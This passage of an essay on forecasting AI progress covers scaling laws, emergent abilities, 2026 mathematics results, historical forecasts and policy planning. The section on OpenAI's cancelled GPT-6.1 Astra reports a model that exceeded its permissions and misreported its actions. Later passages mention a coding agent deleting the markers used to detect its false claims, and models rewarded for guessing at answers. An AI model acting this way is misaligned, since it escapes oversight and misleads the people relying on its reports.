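| 97.5% | 19.5 | 60% |

The five models improve steadily when graded on each correct step, but when only a perfect answer counts, the first two can hardly do the task and the next three rapidly get good at it. A small test can exaggerate this jump, because the second model, with a true success rate of 1%, would score zero on 100 problems about one time in three.

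Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they gave the models more problems, even the small models did better than chance. They also looked at cases where other researchers had labelled an ability emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that over 92% used one of two all-or-nothing scores.

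This makes some jumps predictable, provided the forecaster knows which steps the task needs and how quickly models are improving at them, but the forecast has to be precise. If a forecaster expects 96% accuracy per step and the model reaches 94%, its success rate on the 20-step task will be 29% instead of 44%. Harsh scoring is sometimes appropriate. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number is a failure, so a jump in perfect answers can matter a great deal to users even if the underlying skill grew smoothly.

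Later research found jumps that continuous scoring doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used a continuous score, the probability that models gave to the correct answer, on two sets of exam questions. That probability still began to rise only once a model's loss had fallen below a certain level.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Their scores on an addition task fell into two clusters, which remained when a continuous score was used. If 30% of such runs end in the better cluster, a forecaster who knows that figure still cannot say whether the next model will learn the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps in performance but not all of them.

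### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

Forecasters can try to predict a task score from a model's loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores jumped, fell as models improved, alternately rose and fell, or showed no clear pattern.

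A model's score on multiple-choice questions can fall even as its loss on the right answers improves. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and the three wrong answers 30%, 20% and 10%. It gets the question right. If the next model gives the right answer 45% but one of the wrong answers 50%, it gets the question wrong despite its lower loss on the right answer. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

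Small changes in an experiment can also affect whether its results follow a clear trend. On a test of common sense, Lourie and colleagues found an erratic pattern in one team's results and a clean trend in another's. Both teams had trained models on the same collection of text, but they used different model designs and different numbers of answer choices. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple power law when researchers control the conditions. A laboratory may therefore be able to forecast its own next model far better than an outsider can forecast the next model from any laboratory.

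Newer methods are more accurate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to forecast a model's scores on 66 tasks, and its average error was 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula. But the network needs scores from earlier in the model's training, so it can't make forecasts before that training is under way.

Forecasts of what reinforcement learning will add are at an earlier stage. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the first half of a long training run, and it accurately predicted the second half. That was a twofold extrapolation, compared with ten-thousandfold for GPT-4's loss, and the test problems were of the same type as the training problems. Performance also levelled off at different heights under different training recipes, so a curve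 fitted to one recipe may be wrong for the next.

### The mathematics results of 2026

Open problems in mathematics are scored all or nothing, since a proof with one unfixable error proves nothing. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked them by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a year, so someone who assumed that mathematicians would keep up that pace would have expected two in those six months.

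General measures of AI ability also sped up in 2026, but by far less than sixteenfold. The difference may be partly due to the way errors compound over long tasks. If many problems needed arguments slightly too long for the models of 2025, a moderate gain in reliability could have brought many of them within reach at about the same time. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Some mathematicians forecast the direction of progress. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote on 13 September that AI systems were now resolving major open questions, though three years earlier they could not reliably add two numbers. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) found it hard to imagine the trend continuing for another year but expected it to. Nine days later, in *Open problems, open mathematics*, Auffinger (2026) wrote that none of his colleagues could predict where they would be in even three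 months.

On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, and that it fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. One of the results was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Tim Santens admits in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with the help of the company's internal models.

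No public forecast seems to have named in advance the problems that would fall, and several reasonable rules for guessing would have failed:

- **The famous problems will hold out longest.** The October results included 90 of the 500 problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a ranking by importance that explicitly does not try to forecast which will be solved next. OpenAI therefore had results on at least 18% of the top problems it tried, but on only about 8% of the others.
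- **AI will mostly find counterexamples.** In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, as Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts. That might have suggested a talent for disproof, but only 21% of the October results were counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a smaller share of AI results than of human ones.
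- **The success rate on one list will carry over to another.** By August AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 problems in a benchmark of open questions from Epoch AI, or 6%. OpenAI's rate in October was about 9%, while Leech and colleagues put the rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement at 45%.

The methods were surprising too. Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another, had turned up in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He was stunned to see where it worked, even though he knew the tool better than almost anyone.

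Knowing the results doesn't settle what they will be useful for, either. One result is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which engineers use to break signals into frequencies. The old method takes about *n* log *n* steps, and the new one lowers the power of the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) doesn't expect anyone to use it in practice soon, though he thinks the ideas in these papers could eventually have practical value.

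### Guessing when ignorant

Models of similar overall ability can behave very differently on questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gives models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. It then takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining.

The firm put this share at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Overall rank reveals little about how readily a model guesses. Astra, ranked second, guessed more than five times as readily as Carbon, which had ranked first the month before.

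Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses on 59% of the other 40 and gives about 24 false answers, while the second guesses on 4% of them and gives one or two. A benchmark that counts only correct answers gives both models the same score, but the first would be far more dangerous for a doctor or lawyer who couldn't check its answers.

The difference may come partly from how developers reward their models. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so training will encourage guessing. If a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, the same guess earns 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.25, or −0.125, on average, which is worse than admitting ignorance. Both rules reward knowledge, so a trend in what models know can't show which rule a developer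 will choose.

There is no known published forecast of these rates. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that models would still guess sometimes, but that would not have helped anyone choose between them. The rates are also not strictly comparable, because the firm ran some of the models at different effort settings.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, which had come out that September, especially at working without human help. OpenAI cancelled the release in late September. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026), the company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said that the model did worse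 than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within the work it had permission to do and whether it reported its actions accurately.

OpenAI had the best information about the model and still planned to launch it within weeks, so its staff had probably not expected this result. Outsiders, who had even less information, could have predicted from a trend in capability that the next model would handle longer tasks, but not whether it would be honest about how it had done them. They also could not assume that one version's good behaviour would carry over to the next, even within the same family and after only a few weeks.

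Ganguli and colleagues had forecast the general problem four years earlier. They expected companies to keep building larger models because the overall gains were predictable, but to have trouble anticipating harmful behaviour because the details were unpredictable. They were right about the kind of surprise, but nobody could have used their forecast to identify GPT-6.1 Astra in advance.

The cancellation had little effect on the wider trend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all models. Someone could have correctly predicted that OpenAI would have a more capable model on sale by the end of the year and still easily have been wrong about which model it would be.

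### From average error to specific behaviour

The table lists quantities from broadest to most specific. The last column gives the longest distances that these cases support, and other forecasts of the same type may do worse.

| What someone forecasts | How well it has worked | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of a larger model with the same design | Very well for GPT-4 | 10,000 times the compute |
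| Average success on a set of similar tasks | Well for most of HumanEval, with the hardest problems left out | 1,000 times the compute |
| Combined scores and time horizons across the field | Right direction, but too slow | One to two years |
| Gains from more reinforcement learning | Well for one recipe, on problems like those in training | Twice the compute |
| Score on one chosen task | Smooth trend on 18 of the 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined | Depends on the task and the experiment |
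| Which open problems AI will solve | No known successful forecast | None shown |
| Habits such as guessing or exceeding permission | No known successful forecast | None shown; developers have had to test the finished model |

Predictions become less accurate when there is less to average over. Average error is also easier to predict because developers train models directly to reduce it and choose designs partly because it falls reliably. A habit such as guessing, by contrast, depends on many smaller decisions about training, some of which developers may not make until the model is nearly finished.

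Predictions for some of the lower rows might improve if more people tried to make them. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it planned to register forecasts of various abilities before training large models, and hoped that others would do the same. A laboratory could register such forecasts for guessing rates by measuring the rates in several small models, publishing a range for the next large one, and reporting how often such ranges contain the measured rate.

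## How past forecasts of AI have fared

Laboratories have registered few such forecasts, but people have published looser ones since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. As with chess, the fairest way to score these forecasts is to judge separately whether each got the kind of advance, the date and the method right.

### The first forecasts

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a two-month workshop for ten people at Dartmouth College the following summer. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a carefully chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these goals in a summer.

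Armstrong and colleagues examined the Dartmouth proposal as one of five famous predictions, and they think people in 1955 had good reason to trust it. The organisers knew computers as well as anyone and had broken the problem into parts. But the IBM 701, which one of the organisers, Nathaniel Rochester, had designed, had only 73,728 bits of memory, so the plan assumed that intelligence needs very little of what a brain does.

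The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop aimed to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. Language models now do all four to some degree, so the organisers were right about the kind of progress. Their timing was decades too early, though they had promised only a significant advance on at least one of these problems in a summer. They hoped to describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Nobody has such a description yet, and today's models learned from examples instead. The organisers were not entirely wrong about the method, since their agenda included artificial neurons.

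In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess forecast was thirty years too early. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but they still can't. That same year Good wrote that someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

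Good also wrongly expected skill at chess to come with other abilities. *When Will AI Be Created?*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, quotes Good's 1976 claim that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of ultraintelligence. Chess programs reached that strength in the late 1980s but could do nothing else.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was too pessimistic about AI. In 1965 he compared AI research to alchemy and predicted that its early successes would give way to unexpected difficulties, especially with the ambiguity of human language. He was right about the next few decades, and Armstrong and colleagues think he had good reasons for his prediction. But he also wrongly concluded that no work with digital computers could contribute directly to building intelligent machines.

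### A database of 95 dates

Famous forecasts may be unusual, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a larger collection. Two researchers had searched for AI predictions made since 1950 and found 257, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The forecasts often differed by fifty years or more.

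Armstrong and Sotala then tested two old jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that they expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. This is unfair, since only 12 of the 55 forecasts whose makers' lifespans could be estimated fell within five years of the expected death. The second, that AI is always about twenty years away, has some truth in it. Of the 95 forecasts, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 that had already failed showed much the same pattern. If forecasts keep putting AI about twenty years away as the decades pass, they probably don't reflect how far away it is.

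The study's best-known finding, that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert, so Good, Moravec and Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Both agreed, and Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, wrote that Grace could catch the error because they had published their data.

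Armstrong also sorted the forecasts by profession. Researchers working specifically on human-level AI put it 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their forecasts, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. The samples are small, and people who expect human-level AI soon may be more likely to choose to work on it.

People who expect AI soon may be more likely to publish forecasts, as MIRI points out. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked computer scientists, most of whom had presumably never published a forecast, when computers would show adult human intelligence. Their most common answer was more than fifty years. Fifty years passed without such a machine, so that answer was right, but it covered any later date as well as never.

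Armstrong and Sotala offer an explanation for the inaccurate dates. They distinguish *grind*, which is progress that comes reliably from work and money, from *insight*, which needs an unexpected idea. People can forecast grind fairly well, but insight is harder. Their example of a hard case was the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought was probably not about to be proved because it had gone unproved for so long. According to MIRI, the mathematician David Hilbert could not even predict the order in which problems would be solved. In the 1920s, he expected his whole audience to live to see the Riemann hypothesis proved, some of them to see Fermat's last theorem proved, and none to see a proof that a certain number is transcendental. Mathematicians proved the third within a few years and the second in 1994, but the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved.

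### Dates from hardware

Computing power seems to grow through steady effort, and several forecasters have tried to use it to predict when AI would arrive. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much calculation the retina does and scaled this up to the whole brain, arriving at 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) says the supercomputer arrived in 2008 and calls this part of the forecast nearly perfect.

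He also treats Moravec as having predicted human-level AI for about 2010, which would be a clear failure. Readers disputed this. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, checked the book and found that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038. On that reading, it is too early to judge Moravec's forecast.

At the end of 2011, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, left unchanged his forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. The forecast was based partly on trends in computing, centred on the late 2020s, and assumed no disaster such as a nuclear war.

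Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, used similar trends to make many smaller predictions, which makes his record easier to score. Armstrong and colleagues split his 1999 predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them, allowing two extra years for them to come true. Of the volunteers' 531 judgements, about 42% were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were inconclusive. Kurzweil wrongly predicted, for example, that people would dictate most of their text, but they kept typing even though computers could take dictation by then.

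In two reviews of his own predictions, Kurzweil counted 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147 as correct. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model, which extended trends in computing, deserves more trust than his judgement. They note that experts in other fields are also often better at building models than at making predictions. The volunteers' score of 42% is hard to interpret because they had no rival's predictions to compare with his.

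### Biological anchors

The most thorough forecast of this type is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. Cotra estimated how much training compute it would take to produce AI that transforms the economy, using what people knew about training neural networks and several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. One anchor was the computing done by a human brain, and another was all the computing done by animal brains during evolution. She then forecast how fast spending would grow, chips would get cheaper and better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that she estimated a 10% chance of such AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

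Yudkowsky objected that when AI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires given that knowledge. Only the amount of available computing power has a reliable graph. A new paradigm can completely change how much computing power AI requires, so an estimate for today's methods doesn't give a date for AI built by another method.

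In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky compared forecasting AI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently. He also tested the idea that better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed for the same task. If that were all they did, someone using the methods of 2006 could have played professional-level Go with perhaps 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power, which he found absurd.

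Yudkowsky thought the kind of progress was predictable, and called the eventual arrival of human-level AI "a rare predictable fact about the future". He expected it to arrive before Cotra's date because researchers would look for a method that needed less computing power than the one she had based her estimate on.

Carl Shulman, who had worked on the evolutionary argument with Bostrom, replied that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. More computing also lets researchers run more experiments and makes new algorithms worth using, so he thought forecasters should give computing power the most attention. Another reader, Vanessa Kosoy, asked whether any amount of computing would let a 1960s-style chatbot compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that each algorithm eventually stops benefiting from extra computing, but that new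 ones let progress continue. Overall progress could then follow computing power quite smoothly, even though no single method does.

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reported chess experiments that help to explain the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Shulman. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, but modern hardware had made computing more than a thousand times cheaper, so by that measure hardware mattered more. However, the old algorithms could hardly reach the standard of 2015 on any hardware. The second comparison is more relevant to forecasting powerful AI, because forecasters want to know about a standard that no machine has reached, so the results favour Yudkowsky more than Shulman.

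### Where Cotra's date went wrong

Six years later, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared the forecast with actual progress. Cotra had been close on spending and on the price of computing. But she had expected better algorithms to make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimated 3 times. Because of this and some smaller errors, she forecast that *effective compute*, which counts the amount of computing and how well people use it, would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

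Suppose AI needs a trillion times the effective compute available at the start. Closing that gap takes

- ln(10^12) / ln(3.6) ≈ 22 years at the expected rate
- ln(10^12) / ln(10.7) ≈ 12 years at the measured rate

Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve mainly on six image-recognition models, then lowered it because she thought progress on a broader task would be harder. She wrote that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of her model. When another forecaster put the measured rates into a 2023 model descended from hers, the predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

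Cotra's median of 2052 can't be called wrong yet, but few forecasters now defend it. Yudkowsky was right that the growth of knowledge would make the date obsolete, and about the direction in which it would be off. So far, he has been wrong to expect that a new paradigm would be the cause. According to Astral Codex Ten, reasoning models are too small a break to count as one, and the leading systems of 2026 are still large neural networks that companies improve partly by adding compute. The strongest part of Cotra's forecast was therefore its method, which Yudkowsky had thought was the part she could least rely on.

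### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in late 2021 about whether AI progress would be smooth. Christiano expected most measures of technology and the economy to follow their trends, with AI's effects building up visibly over several years. Yudkowsky expected life to look fairly normal until a sudden change, and thought people could always find a smooth trend afterwards. They struggled to find anything to bet on because both would extrapolate the same trends over the next few years.

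Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at 8%, and that one would solve the hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or higher. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results, and Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had won.

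Yudkowsky had given the result twice the probability that Christiano had, so by Bayes' rule an observer who trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about 10%, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. But both men thought a gold medal unlikely, and Christiano had said beforehand that people would learn little about trends from the bet, since theorem-proving programs had hardly any trend to extend. He was also right about the hardest problem, which neither company's model solved.

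The method also surprised people. In the discussion of the bet, several readers expected specialised programs that would turn geometry into algebra or work through equations mechanically. Willison (2025) reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that OpenAI instead used a general reasoning model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

### Forecasts with scores

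In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks. They expected the best model in June 2022 to score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but it scored 50.3%. They had not expected a score that high until 2025. On a broad set of exam questions, they expected 57.1% and the best model scored 67.5%. But they overestimated how well image-recognition systems would resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

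The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on short-range questions. You On AI Field Guide's *The 9.7 Percent* reports that the superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened in AI, and the experts 24.6%. A low average doesn't by itself show poor forecasting, since someone who divides her probability equally among ten possible scores will always give the right one 10%. But both groups expected too little progress. The superforecasters gave an Olympiad gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance, and the experts gave it 8.6%. These questions all depended on the same boom in language models, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to several separate ones.

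In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere suggests why good short-range forecasters might miss a surprise. A catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year will take fifty years on average to occur. Until it does, someone who always says 0% will have a better record than someone who correctly says 2%. People who built their reputations on short-range questions may therefore have learned to expect little change.

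In August 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. He anticipated models that reason in steps, training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports. He expected AI to match experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but a system from Meta reached a strong human level in 2022. He also expected AI propaganda to have helped split the internet into separate political territories by 2026, which has not happened on anything like the scale he described. The story is impressive, but he gave no probabilities for its events, so nobody can score it as they can the forecasts in a contest.

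### The revisions of November 2026

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which revised its forecasts on 10 November 2026 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of the update's authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development substantially. Before the revision, none of them gave better than even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Nextgov/FCW reported that month that Sentinel, another forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

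We don't yet know whether these forecasts are right, and agreement between the groups is weak evidence that they are, because the groups follow the same news. The first forecast will be easy to check soon. Suppose a sceptic gives a 5% chance that AI will beat experts at virtually everything before 2028, and the project gives a 50% chance. If this happens, the project will have given the actual outcome ten times the probability that the sceptic did. If it doesn't, the sceptic will have given the actual outcome only 1.9 times the probability that the project did (0.95/0.50).

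Survey forecasts have moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. In the later survey, their median date for the automation of all labour was 2116. Employers would need time to adopt such machines, but probably not 69 years, so the researchers' answers depended heavily on the question's framing. The size of the revision in a single year is another reason to treat these dates with caution.

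### Counting the failures

Forecasts about the kind of progress AI will make look better than they are, because forecasts with no deadline can never fail and people remember the hits more than the misses. Yudkowsky warned that someone in 2040 will be able to find a trend that AI followed from 2020, though nobody can say now which trend it will be. In 1999 he wrongly expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and expected self-improving AI to transform the world in 2020.

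The table includes forecasts that certain machines would not be built. It covers well-known forecasts, not a random sample. "Open" means that nobody can yet tell whether the forecast was right.

| Forecast | Kind | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth organisers, 1955: machines that use language and improve themselves | Right | Decades too early | Mostly wrong |
| Simon, 1957: a computer chess champion within ten years | Right | 30 years too early | None specified |
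| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 | Open | Too early | Right so far about neural networks |
| Dreyfus, 1965: digital computers will not become intelligent | Wrong | None given | Wrong to rule out digital computers |
| Good, 1976: grandmaster chess will nearly bring ultraintelligence | Wrong | None given | None specified |
| Most common answer to Michie, 1973: no adult-level AI for fifty years | Open | Right | None specified |
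| Cotra, 2020: AI that transforms the economy, with even odds by 2052 | Open | Probably too late | Right so far |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021: Olympiad gold by 2025 | Right that it was possible | Both thought it unlikely | None specified |

People have been best at predicting the kinds of abilities AI would gain, but mainly when they named one ability at a time. They were much worse at predicting which abilities would arrive together, as Good's mistake about chess shows, and it is too early to judge forecasts of the broadest kind, powerful AI. Forecasts of method have gone well when the method already existed, as it did for Cotra, and badly otherwise. Forecasts of dates have been the least accurate, and a fixed correction would not have helped, because Simon and Good expected machines decades too early, while most people who forecast benchmark scores in 2021 and 2022 expected them too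 late.

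## What can be planned for when only the kind is known

Someone who trusts a forecast that powerful AI is coming can act on it without trusting forecasts of its date or design. A government that wants people who can test AI models has to recruit and train them whichever company builds the models. But engineers building a tool to inspect a model's reasoning have to know what form that reasoning will take.

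### Sorting decisions

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when powerful AI arrives. Some are worth having whether it comes in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes through a completely different method. Examples are technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international talks. Other policies suit only some dates, as immediate strict safety requirements suit an early arrival and a wait-and-see approach to jobs suits a later one. The table sorts some decisions by the AI's design as well as its arrival date.

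| Decision | Does the date matter? | Does the design matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a body to test AI models | Roughly, since it takes years to build up expertise | Very little |
| Protect laboratories against theft | Roughly | A little, since today's models are files that a thief can copy |
| Expand unemployment insurance and retraining | Roughly, since new laws take years | Very little, though the cost of running the AI does |
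| Build a tool to inspect a model's reasoning | Yes | Yes, since a tool that reads written reasoning is useless if the model doesn't write it down |
| Choose between guarding against one dangerous agent and guarding against many interacting services | Roughly | Yes |

A planner who can't predict when a kind of AI will arrive can still decide in advance which developments should trigger a response. Sarma and colleagues suggest basing security measures on what a model has been shown to do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Labour policy can respond to actual job losses and wages, but only if governments have already set up programmes to fund the response.

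General measures can still be wasteful. Sarma and colleagues point out that rules cost small companies proportionally more than large ones, and that nobody can count the research that a rule discouraged. Hiring testing staff is less risky because they would be useful even if AI improved slowly.

### A small decision

Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that powerful AI will arrive within its planning period. It is considering two measures, each of which costs $10 million and would prevent $40 million of harm if powerful AI arrives and the measure works on it. One is a testing body, which works on any design. Its expected benefit is

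0.7 × $40 million = $28 million

The other is a tool that works only on models that reason in written words. If the government thinks there is a 30% chance that powerful AI will take that form, given that it arrives, the tool's expected benefit is

0.7 × 0.3 × $40 million = $8.4 million

Both the testing body and the tool rest on the same forecast, but only the testing body is worth its cost. The tool would become worth buying if the chance of that design rose above about 36%. This might happen if the government waited, since McCarthy could name the winning chess design once the machine was less than a decade away. It might also happen if the government came to expect powerful AI very soon, because a new method would have less time to replace today's. But if the tool takes five years to build, a government that waits for certainty may get it too late. Paying a few researchers to keep the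 option open could be better than buying the tool or ignoring it.

The answer also depends heavily on the size of the harm. If the tool could prevent $4 billion of harm, spending $10 million on it would be worthwhile even with a 1% chance that it suits the design. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any precaution this way. Governments can't afford every precaution, so they have to compare them, and those that work on many designs will often be the better choice.

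### Safety research before the design is known

Researchers who want to make powerful AI safe face the same choice, and in the 2010s they disagreed about it. *MIRI's Approach* (2015) proposed working on problems that people could not solve even if the task were much easier. Its example was a computer the size of Jupiter whose only goal was to make as much diamond as possible.

With that much computing power, programmers would know how to maximise a score. The computer could treat every possible program, up to some length, as a guess about how its actions lead to scores, discard those that didn't fit its observations, and take the actions that the rest predicted would score highest. But there is no ready-made score for making diamond. The computer would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and count those bonded into diamond. It would also have to keep recognising diamond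 after learning that atoms are made of smaller particles. Nobody knew how to write such a program, so MIRI concluded that the missing ideas would be useful whatever design AI eventually had.

MIRI used chess as its precedent. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a program could, in principle, play perfectly. Deep Blue was far too slow to run that program in full, but its builders used the concepts behind it.

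One reader replied that unlimited computing power might direct attention to the wrong problems, and expected that just trying to build capable AI would lead researchers to work out how a machine can model the world at several levels. In the same discussion, MIRI's author imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI builds its model of the world. He expected the programmer to have an explanation, but wondered whether the reader expected an answer like "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time".

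Today's developers would mostly have to give the second answer. Language models can discuss diamond as a gem, as a lattice of atoms and as a collection of particles, though nobody designed a data structure for this. The harder half of MIRI's problem remains, because nobody can guarantee that a trained model will pursue the goal its makers intended. MIRI also warned that powerful searches reach their targets in unexpected ways. In a 2002 experiment, a program that was supposed to design an oscillating circuit instead made a radio that picked up a signal from a nearby computer. A more recent case is the coding agent that deleted the markers used to detect its false claims. The problem MIRI identified remained after the design of AI systems changed, but the laboratories built those systems without the theory MIRI hoped to supply.

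In 2016, Christiano argued for studying the methods that already existed. He called powerful AI "prosaic" if it was built by scaling up those methods, without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. He said only that the chance of prosaic AI was above 10%, but thought it deserved the most attention because researchers could start working on it immediately. He also thought it was more likely if powerful AI came soon, which is when early safety work would be most valuable.

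He argued against waiting until the design is known. Suppose there are four equally likely designs, and research on one is useless for the others. Researchers who pick one now have a one in four chance of being right, so knowing the design in advance would make their work at most four times as productive. That is a real loss, but it is smaller if some of the research carries over between designs.

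Of the three, Christiano's guess about design has held up best. The leading systems of 2026 are scaled-up neural networks improved by reinforcement learning. He also worried that reinforcement learning would optimise whatever was easy to score instead of what people wanted, and that worry fits models that guess at answers because guessing earns points. Still, one correct guess doesn't show that betting on current methods is generally wise. Studying the right type of system also hasn't solved the problem, as OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates. Some MIRI researchers thought that making such systems safe was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem is unsolvable, and that if this one was unsolvable, people would need to find out early so they could agree not to build the systems.

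In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected powerful AI to be a growing collection of services, including some that develop new services. He questioned whether it would be a single agent pursuing its own goals, and expected agents to be one optional product among many. A translation service might contain a great deal of knowledge about history and chemistry but use it only to translate. Developers could test each service before release.

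*MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015) sketched a way to get safe specialists from an AI that nobody understands. Developers would have the AI produce the smallest program that could still learn, which would leave out most of the AI's knowledge of the world. They would then teach each copy of that program only what its job required. A system that designed aircraft might never learn anything about politics or human language.

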